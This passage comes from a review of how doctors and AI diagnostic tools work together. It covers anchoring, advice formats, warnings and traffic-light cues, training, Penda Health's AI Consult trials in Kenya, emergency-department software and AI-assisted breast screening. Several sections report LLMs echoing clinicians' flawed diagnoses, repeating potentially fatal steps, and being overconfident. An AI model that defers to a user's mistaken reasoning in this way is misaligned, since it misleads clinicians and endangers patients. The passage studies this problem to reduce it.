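An AI can't copy an answer it hasn't seen, so hiding the doctor's diagnosis is a more direct remedy than telling the AI to ignore it, which Everett's and Lopez's teams both tried without success. The doctor would record a diagnosis in the patient's file, the software would send the case to the AI without it, and the screen would show both answers. In the essay *When you work with intelligent machines*, Bihorac (2026), an academic physician, proposes this as a test for any hospital buying a diagnostic tool. The doctor and the AI would each record an impression before either sees the other's, and the hospital would then look at what happens when they disagree.

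Bihorac reports that W. Michael Brode, in a review for *JAMA Internal Medicine*, recommends that doctors form an assessment before consulting AI. This keeps the AI from influencing the doctor's first answer, but the AI may still anchor on that answer if the doctor enters it in the chat. Lopez and colleagues recommend that users of compliant models get the AI's list before entering their own reasoning, though a doctor who does this may anchor on the list. A doctor can follow both recommendations by writing down a diagnosis where the AI can't see it, then asking for the AI's list.

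The AI can still comment on the doctor's reasoning afterwards if the software has stored the AI's first answer and shows it unchanged. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) used a similar sequence with several AI roles, each representing a medical specialty. Each role wrote its own opinion before a joint discussion. The final reports scored higher than the main role's initial opinion on all five criteria compared, although the discussion also gave the models more time and text to work with. Bokov and colleagues caution that pressure to reach consensus can suppress a correct minority view. In a discussion between one doctor and one AI, the suppressed view could be the doctor's or the AI's.

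If the AI has to be given the doctor's view, it helps to express doubt about that view. Lopez and colleagues put a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's input. With GPT-5, the flawed list had reduced accuracy from 75.5% to 65.1%, and the statement removed this loss without reducing the benefit of a good list. A doctor who has anchored on heart failure feels no doubt and wouldn't think to write this, so the software would have to add it every time.

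Asking the AI repeatedly and keeping only the recommendations that appear in most of its answers is less reliable. In the same experiments, this removed most of the dangerous recommendations that models had picked up from the clinician. On average, models repeated 32% of the steps that could cause a patient's death at least once in 20 runs, and 5% in more than half of the runs. But GPT-4o repeated 30% of them in more than half of its runs. A majority vote removes occasional errors, but it keeps the doctor's mistake when the model repeats it in most runs.

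Everett's trial had no group in which the doctor answered first and the AI saw only the vignette. If doctors in such a group corrected more of their errors than doctors whose AI had read their answers, the difference would show how much the AI's echoing of those answers hinders correction, because the groups would differ only in what the AI had seen. A few participants came close to this by accident when they forgot to paste in their answers, but there were at most six.

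Hiding the diagnosis also doesn't make the AI fully independent, because the doctor's view can still shape the file the AI reads. If the file is slanted, the AI may reach the same wrong diagnosis as the doctor. Kostopoulou and colleagues noted in 2014 that doctors may fail to check findings that don't fit their hypothesis, or record them as normal. If the breathless man's doctor never examines his calves, the file won't record whether they are swollen, which can be a sign of a clot in the leg. The file will also contain the triage nurse's line. A cautious hospital might withhold that line from the AI's first reading, but it should not withhold the history of heart failure, which is true and relevant.

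## Which ways of presenting AI advice help doctors catch errors?

An AI that hasn't seen the doctor's diagnosis can still be wrong, and the doctor then has to notice. The way the software presents its advice might make this easier. It can show a bare answer, a list, an argument, a warning or only an objection. But a design that just makes doctors more suspicious of all advice could easily backfire. In the CORA study, rejecting good advice hurt doctors' performance more than accepting bad advice did, so they needed to get better at telling good advice from bad.

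### Reasons, lists and bare answers

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for advice from GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to receive advice in one of these formats or to work without AI. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan, which gave 2,020 assessments in total. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the advice.

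One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A second saw five possible diagnoses, the most likely first, each with a short justification. The third saw a single diagnosis with the step-by-step reasoning behind it.

| Format | GPT-4 right | Doctors' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Doctors gave GPT-4's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
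| List of five | 65% (first answer), 80% (anywhere in the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80%, counting the first answer |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors judge when to trust GPT-4. The last column shows that doctors who saw the reasoning resisted wrong advice better than those who saw the list, but only about as well as those who saw a bare answer.

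The groups also received advice of different quality. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, but when it wrote a list, its first answer was right in only 13. Doctors given better advice should do better even if they treat it the same way. A doctor who gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4 did not necessarily follow it, since some doctors would have made the same mistake alone.

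To make the comparison fairer, the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In these cases, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. Radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the bare answer and 77.6% without AI. The percentages and group sizes suggest that eight of the 20 cases met this criterion, and with accuracy this high, GPT-4 was probably right in all eight. If so, doctors use good advice about equally well whether it comes as a list or as step-by-step reasoning, but the analysis can't show which format helps them catch bad advice.

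Another analysis kept all 20 cases and adjusted for whether the advice was right. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 2.8 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the list. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, and some were probably more convincing than others. The reasoning may well help, but the trial doesn't show how much of the 12-point difference came from doctors catching errors.

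The list's poor result is surprising, because considering several diagnoses is the textbook remedy for premature closure. But doctors normally have to come up with the alternatives themselves, and here GPT-4 supplied them. Spitzer and colleagues point to research on fault trees, diagrams that break a problem down into its possible causes. People who see such a diagram tend to overlook causes missing from it, and a longer list can look more complete. If the breathless man's doctor reads "heart failure, pneumonia, bronchitis, asthma, anaemia", the doctor may feel that the search for alternatives is finished even though nobody has thought of a clot.

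The ranking could add to the problem by marking one answer as the best. Kostopoulou's lists, which helped family doctors, were unranked. However, the orthopaedic doctors studied by Li and colleagues seem to have benefited from a ranked list.

An explanation is probably most useful when it makes the answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only if checking took less effort than solving the task alone. A radiologist can check "there is a mass in the left kidney" by looking at the scan. "The symptoms are typical of heart failure" is much harder to check, because many patients with other conditions have the same symptoms.

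### One recommendation or several options

Lists also did no better than a single answer in a larger trial, this time about treatment. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested 228 American critical care doctors on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors decided how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

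The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to see the AI's top recommendation, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every doctor also treated one case without AI.

| Advice | Doctors' decisions that were optimal | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
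| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The AI was worse than the doctors at these cases, but doctors who saw its recommendation did not get worse. They may have improved, but the difference from working alone was not significant. Showing a single recommendation worked significantly better than showing options to avoid, but not significantly better than showing options to consider.

Sivaraman and colleagues found that many doctors adapted poor recommendations. The possible treatments formed a grid, with the amount of fluid on one axis and the amount of blood-pressure drugs on the other. When the recommended treatment was poor, doctors tended to choose one next to it, and neighbouring treatments were far more often optimal than those further away. Seven doctors wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. One felt as if somebody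 were watching and judging the decision.

This may not carry over to diagnosis. A doctor can improve a poor treatment recommendation by giving a little less fluid, but can't adjust a diagnosis of heart failure partway toward a blood clot. The doctors also did not simply reject bad advice. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% when they worked alone, and the increase was about the same whether the recommendation was good or poor.

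### Prompts before accepting advice

Software can also use prompts that require doctors to think before accepting an answer, a form of cognitive forcing for AI users. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, a 2026 study of AI-assisted writing, describes the best-known test, in which Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such prompts reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. It also notes that people often found the most effective prompts frustrating or cumbersome.

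Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three kinds of prompt failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on their judgments. The prompts did least for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who might have needed them most. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) found that having to write an answer first did not reduce the harm from the AI's errors in a non-medical writing task. People also relied on the AI more when they no longer had to write first, perhaps to save effort. Similarly, a tiring prompt for one patient could leave a doctor less careful with the next.

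In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu had 20 doctors in Japan read 20 patient histories, each with an AI's list of ten diagnoses. Half of the doctors also had to judge whether the right diagnosis was on the list. These doctors diagnosed 41.5% of the cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others, which was not a significant difference.

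Doctors correctly judged whether a list included the right diagnosis 61.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, since exactly half of the lists included it. A doctor more or less has to know the diagnosis to tell whether it is missing, so answering the extra question required the knowledge that doctors lacked. Even when they judged the list correctly, they diagnosed the patient correctly only 54.5% of the time. With ten doctors per group, the study could have missed a useful benefit, but its results show no sign of one.

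The simplest approach is to have doctors record their own answer before seeing the AI's, but this protects only weakly against wrong advice. The trial reported in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It randomly assigned 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult cases with or without GPT-5. Those with GPT-5 first gave up to three diagnoses, then saw a fixed suggestion that they could not question. Their final three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for participants without AI.

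In the kidney trial, only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Wrong advice therefore did little harm overall, but this figure doesn't show how well the doctors resisted it, because the trial's totals show that the 69 include any answers GPT-5 agreed with. It can't be compared directly with the CORA study, where doctors lost 17 of 48, since that figure counts only cases where the AI was wrong.

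These doctors made many more errors by not accepting good advice. GPT-5 offered the right diagnosis in 178 cases that participants had missed, and they corrected 85 of them (48%). Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that the fixed format may have encouraged careful thought, but the study had no live-chat group for comparison.

### An AI that only raises objections

The AI could also leave the diagnosis to the doctor and point out only the findings that don't fit it. For the breathless man, it might write that his lungs sound clear and his weight hasn't changed, neither of which fits worsening heart failure very well. The doctor would have no other diagnosis to copy and would have to work out what else could explain the findings. This resembles guided reflection, except that the AI would list the findings against the diagnosis, which are the ones the doctor is most likely to overlook.

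*Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises an editorial by Rodman and Zwaan that gives this idea some support. They suggest that visible disagreement between doctor and AI may prompt critical thinking, even when the AI is imperfect.

The evidence on AI criticism is so far indirect. The AI in *From Tool to Teammate* criticised the doctor's diagnoses but also gave its own, so that trial can't isolate the effect of the criticism. The sepsis trial comes closer to a direct test, because its options to avoid ruled treatments out without recommending one. These options did not help. When the AI wrongly advised against a good treatment, doctors chose that treatment in only 4.1% of cases, compared with 15.5% when they worked alone, so wrong objections can mislead doctors just as wrong answers can. However, the AI did not have the doctor's plan, so it could not give reasons against it.

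Doctors may not like AI that only raises objections. In the sepsis trial, 23 participants who saw options to avoid wrote that they would rather know what to do. Clinicians interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) also appreciated clear recommendations, and some found a risk level alone hard to interpret. Objections also take time to answer. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that comments on clinicians' notes, and the more often it intervened, the more extra time clinicians spent on the visit.

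An AI critic also has to avoid objecting to correct diagnoses, but an LLM told to find problems will usually find some anyway. To test whether criticism works better than an answer, researchers could give two groups of doctors the same AI and show one group its diagnosis and the other only its objections. The test would need many cases in which the doctor's initial diagnosis was correct.

### Warnings and confidence ratings

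ChatGPT's website warns users that the chatbot can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students in Turkey. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three patients, then read an argument, supposedly from ChatGPT, for the one they had not chosen. They switched diagnoses in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

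Students who rarely follow advice have little reason to heed a warning against it, so the result may not apply to people who trust ChatGPT more. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, with neither diagnosis clearly right, so the trial could show whether the warning made students more resistant to the advice, but not whether it helped them catch errors.

A warning about a particular answer can help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the follow-up to Qazi's trial with planted errors, 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six vignettes, and the recommendations for three of them contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and the second was a percentage and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers had calculated from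 ratings by three LLMs from different model families.

The doctors with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9). If the cues helped only in the three cases with errors, they raised scores in those cases by about 15 points, roughly half of what the doctors in the first trial might have lost to the planted errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* doesn't report testing the two cues separately. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the gain, because the general accuracy figure doesn't show which three answers are wrong.

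The light was in effect another second opinion, from three models instead of one. That should work well for errors the researchers planted, since nothing would lead the other models to make the same ones. A model's natural errors may be harder to catch, because the same triage note could mislead all four models. The light would then be green, and the doctor would trust the wrong answer even more.

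A red light was also more likely to mean a real error in the trial than it would be on a ward, because more of the trial's answers were wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones (invented figures). When half of the answers are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark a real error. When only one answer in ten is wrong, 47% do. Most red lights would then be false alarms, and doctors might start to ignore them.

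Showing the LLM's own confidence would be easier, but *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* cites recent studies suggesting that models may be systematically overconfident. A figure for past accuracy can also go out of date without users noticing, as it did in Schlicker's heart-sound experiment.

### Teaching people to question AI

If changing how AI advice is presented doesn't help doctors catch enough errors, medical schools have good reason to try teaching students to be critical of AI. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 111 medical students correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly raise it.

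However, these students were beginners who had not yet started their main clinical rotations, and they got only 21% of the 25 multiple-choice questions right without explanations (EndoAI, 2026). If each question had five options, guessing would have scored 20%. It is hard to evaluate an explanation without knowing the subject, so the trial is weak evidence about how doctors would react. The trial also did not test any teaching.

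In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they seem to have noticed that it changed their minds without knowing whether the change was for the better. There was no comparison group that missed the lecture, so we can't tell whether the lecture prevented some of the bad changes.

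Xin and colleagues followed 372 senior students who used AI under supervision for 12 months. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) report in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* that students who engaged more with AI later scored higher on AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. They suggest that supervision may explain why these students benefited and Teng's did not. But Xin's students rated themselves on questionnaires, and students who feel they think more critically may not catch more errors.

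So far, this teaching seems to have the same main weakness as lessons about bias. Students who know that a chatbot can be wrong still have to work out when it is wrong, as Qazi's trained doctors did. But it is too early to say that the new courses have failed, because their students haven't been compared with untrained groups.

Lessons about AI do have two advantages over the older training. A teacher can plant errors in an AI's output, let students look for them and immediately show them what they missed, the kind of feedback that helped the residents in Brazil. And some of the lessons, such as leaving one's own diagnosis out of the chat, don't depend on noticing anything.

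### Different procedures for different tasks

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose four zones of work between doctors and AI, so that the procedure can vary with the task. One way to draw such zones is to sort tasks by whether the doctor or the AI is more likely to be right. Because that differs between tasks, a single procedure won't suit them all.

**The AI is clearly better.** *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* reports that radiologists were least accurate on the scans that an AI most confidently rated low-risk, because they flagged so many harmless ones as suspicious. The comparison favours the AI, since the researchers had picked out the scans on which it was reliable. Still, a hospital might let the AI clear such scans alone, an option also described in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the radiologists' society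 RSNA. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* goes further, arguing that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than the two together, so a doctor's corrections could harm patients.

**When the doctor is clearly better**, the doctor should decide and the AI could stay in the background. In the sepsis cases, for example, the AI's recommendations looked better on average than what the doctors did across 6,928 past patients, but this advantage disappeared in several groups of complex patients. A hospital that looked only at the average would have trusted the AI too much with these patients.

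**The doctor and the AI each catch errors that the other makes.** In the case of the breathless man, the AI may better estimate how often clots occur in patients with heart failure, while the doctor can see that the man has a swollen calf. This works best when the doctor and the AI form their opinions independently.

**The doctor and the AI disagree, and nobody can tell who is right.** If the doctor is sure of heart failure and the AI suggests a clot, more argument may not help, but a blood test or a scan could. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, call such disagreements particularly thorny. Some clinicians in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* worried about the legal consequences of overruling a recommendation that stays in the patient's record. A hospital could reduce this worry by deciding in advance which disagreements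 require a further test or a colleague's opinion.

It is hard to know which zone a patient belongs to. The breathless man looks like a routine case of heart failure, so a hospital that sorted patients by first impression would put him in the wrong zone. The boundaries between zones also change with each new model.

### Which designs have been tested on clinicians

Randomised trials have tested some of these designs on clinicians, though usually only once and on written cases.

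| Design | Trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Spitzer and colleagues, 101 radiologists | More accurate than a bare answer or a list, partly because the advice was better |
| One recommendation instead of several options | Sivaraman and colleagues, 228 doctors | Better than options to avoid, not clearly better than no AI |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors | 7.6 points higher with planted errors |
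| Prompt to judge the AI's list | Sakamoto and colleagues, 20 doctors | No clear effect |
| Fixed suggestion after the doctor's own answer | Bentegeac and colleagues, 97 participants | Better than no AI, but no other format for comparison |

Three proposals still rest on argument alone: an AI that only criticises the doctor's diagnosis, courses on AI's limits, and a different procedure in each zone. The traffic light has the most direct evidence that it helps doctors deal with wrong advice, but it has not yet been tested on errors that the models made themselves.

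## Do the gains reach patients in ordinary care?

Researchers have tested most of these designs on written cases. In a clinic, a better diagnosis helps only if it changes the patient's treatment. The fullest evidence from ordinary care comes from AI Consult, a program that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a private chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Officers may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

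### A checker that nobody has to open

The first version of Penda's software gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes the second version, which runs automatically. Whenever the clinician fills in the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines field in the electronic record and moves on, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, usually within three seconds.

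Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can click or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change anything.

Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also had to limit red alerts, because clinicians start to ignore a system that interrupts too often. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert, but most gaps in the patient's history no longer do.

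NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool showed a yellow box with a prompt to check his heart because it was beating fast. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have sent him home without the prompt. Her first diagnosis looks like premature closure, which the prompt countered by drawing her attention to a finding she already had, the fast heartbeat.

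The check on the diagnosis is more prone to echoing the clinician's answer, because GPT-4o has already been given it. In Lopez's experiments, a clinician's flawed list misled GPT-4o more than any other model. A green result is also weak reassurance, because physicians who later reviewed Penda's notes found a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was green, compared with 46% where it was red.

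### Fewer errors in the notes

In early 2025, Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians at 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The study covers 39,849 visits, though the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies diagnostic errors in roughly 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it.

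The physicians found many errors but often disagreed about them. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was a diagnostic error was low (kappa 0.23). They also judged the visits from the clinicians' notes, and a correct diagnosis with thin notes can look like a mistake. AI Consult led clinicians to write more (about 600 characters per visit by the end, compared with 490), so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping.

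The 16% reduction also includes the effect of a management campaign. In the first month, when clinicians had the tool but little encouragement to use it, the reduction in diagnostic errors was 6%, with an interval from 6% more errors to 17% fewer. Penda then coached the clinicians who had AI Consult and told each one how often they left a red alert unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in this group and stayed at about 40% in the other, where the software ran silently.

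OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. Patients reported no clear benefit. Roughly a week after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with AI Consult did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but about 60% of patients gave no answer. The median visit lasted 16 minutes with AI Consult and 13 minutes without it.

### The trial with patients' outcomes

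A second study mainly examined patients' outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. This time, clinicians had no extra incentive to use the tool. The researchers followed 9,691 patients who visited between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits but had no role in the research.

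Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. "Treatment failure" meant the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Family physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as failures.

| Outcome | Odds with AI Consult compared with no AI Consult (95% confidence interval) |
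|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Better rating for the recorded diagnosis | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Better rating for the treatment plan | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Correct use of antibiotics for fever | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Diagnosis of malnutrition in young children | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |

Treatment failed for 102 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 without it (2.0%). The estimate in the top row is still 23% lower odds of failure with AI Consult, because it adjusts for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The split between the two groups varied widely by clinic. At one clinic, 90 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 585 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 1,088 and 401. If treatment failed more often at clinics where most patients were in the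 AI group, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment is sensible, but there is no apparent benefit without it. NPR reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" and did not mention that the AI group had more of them.

In absolute terms, the estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That may well be right, but the results are also compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a very small harm. With about 20 failures per 1,000 to begin with, 13 fewer would be a reduction of more than half.

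The notes clearly improved, but the specific decisions in the last three rows did not. These comparisons involve fewer patients, so the tool could still have helped. Clinicians could also copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, which would improve the notes without changing their own thinking.

Doctors on the trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of these cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. As in the CORA study, clinicians not taking good advice seems to have been a bigger problem than clinicians following bad advice. The reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool, though a trial of this size could easily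 miss a rare harm.

### What a 14-day outcome can miss

Most patients in primary care recover whatever diagnosis the clinician records. In the trial, 60% of patients had a fever or an infection, and many of these illnesses clear up without the right treatment. If about 35% of visits include a diagnostic error but only 2% end in treatment failure, then at least 33 of every 35 errors cause no harm detectable within two weeks.

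If every treatment failure came from a diagnostic error and AI Consult prevented 16% of those errors, as in the earlier study, failures would fall from 20 to about 17 per 1,000. This assumes that the prevented errors were no more dangerous than the rest. Agweyu's team had planned the trial to detect a fall from 20 to 10. A rough calculation with the team's assumptions suggests that detecting a fall to 17 would take around 80,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

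Some benefits also appear only after follow-up ends, so they aren't counted. If Njeri had sent the baby home, his cold would probably have been gone by day 14, and a follow-up call might have recorded a success. A good decision can even look like a failure. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic may look for one elsewhere if a clinician rightly refuses.

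The two groups may also have differed less than they appear to. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same chain of clinics, so some of the officers without AI Consult may have used it until the week before and still been applying what they learned from it.

### Diagnostic software in emergency departments

A trial can avoid some of these problems by choosing patients who are harder to diagnose. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports the DDX-BRO trial, which studied 1,204 patients at four Swiss emergency departments. The patients had abdominal pain, an unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. The departments alternated between periods with and without Isabel Pro, an older kind of diagnostic software that is not an LLM. After taking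 the history and examining the patient, a resident entered the findings into the software and received a list of possible diagnoses.

The main outcome was any warning sign of poor diagnosis within 14 days: a changed diagnosis, unplanned medical care, an unexpected move to intensive care or death. It occurred in 18% of patients with the software and 18% without it. The interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.71 to 1.30, so the true rate with the software could plausibly be between about 13% and 22%.

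This outcome was more common than treatment failure was in Kenya, but it was also a rough measure of diagnosis. Specialists who reviewed a sample of records found a missed opportunity in only 54% of patients with a warning sign. The part of the outcome closest to diagnosis was whether the diagnosis later changed. It did in 7% of patients with the software and 9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Unplanned care was slightly more common with the software, which cancelled out this difference in the overall outcome.

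The software may not have changed how doctors thought. It was meant to broaden the list of diagnoses they considered, yet they recorded no alternative to their main diagnosis for 79% of patients with the software and 78% without it. Hautz and colleagues had made sure that doctors almost always used the software. But residents also discussed every patient with a senior doctor, who may already have suggested the missing alternatives.

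Hautz and colleagues also explain why software that helps with vignettes may not help in a hospital. A vignette contains all the information, so the only possible errors are in reasoning. In an emergency department, doctors collect the information piece by piece and may never find the decisive fact, such as the breathless man's swollen calf, and the software can't use a finding that nobody has entered.

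A more recent trial, ALLIANCE, tested a newer product but used written cases. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues gave 82 doctors in Germany and Norway three descriptions of patients with rheumatic diseases. Half of the doctors could use Prof. Valmed, an LLM system approved for medical use in Europe, and the others used their normal sources. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), doctors with Prof. Valmed were right in 33.3% of cases and the others in 35.0%. Doctors with the AI took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others.

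All the doctors first answered without help, and Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that their accuracy was 22.2% in the AI group and 23.3% in the control group. Without a control group, the AI group's 11-point gain would have seemed to come from Prof. Valmed, but doctors who looked things up in the usual way improved just as much. Li's results in orthopaedic doctors are hard to interpret for the same reason.

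Prof. Valmed alone was also right in 33.3% of cases, so its users may mostly have adopted its answers. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, well above their accuracy. Saving two minutes per case could help in a busy clinic, but with two in three diagnoses wrong, doctors might do better to use that time to check their answers.

### Breast screening with one reader or two

The best results for patients come from screening, where AI has changed the procedure. In the Swedish breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which AI assessed the images first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI sent high-risk images to two radiologists and all others to one, and gave the radiologists decision support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence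 in Screening Mammography* reports that this reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening, so they include cancers that the radiologists missed.

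| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, were less common with AI than without it. But the ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than the rate without it, and it did.

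It is also unclear how much the extra detections help. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Chance may explain part of this gap. If it doesn't, most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Even so, a programme that does at least as well with 44% less reading has a clear benefit.

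*Augmentation or erosion?* separates such tasks from open-ended diagnosis. Reading a mammogram involves one main question, whether it shows signs of cancer. The AI gets the same image as the radiologist, so it doesn't depend on notes that a doctor has already slanted towards one diagnosis. Researchers can also check the result, because most missed cancers eventually become apparent. For the breathless man, the closest equivalent would be an AI that reads lung scans for clots. Even if it did this very well, it could help him only after a doctor had suspected a clot and ordered the scan.

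### Skills after months with AI

These trials compare clinicians with and without AI at one time, so they can't show how clinicians change as they get used to it. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on AI could erode clinicians' skills. They cite a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), of four centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible bowel growths during colonoscopy. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

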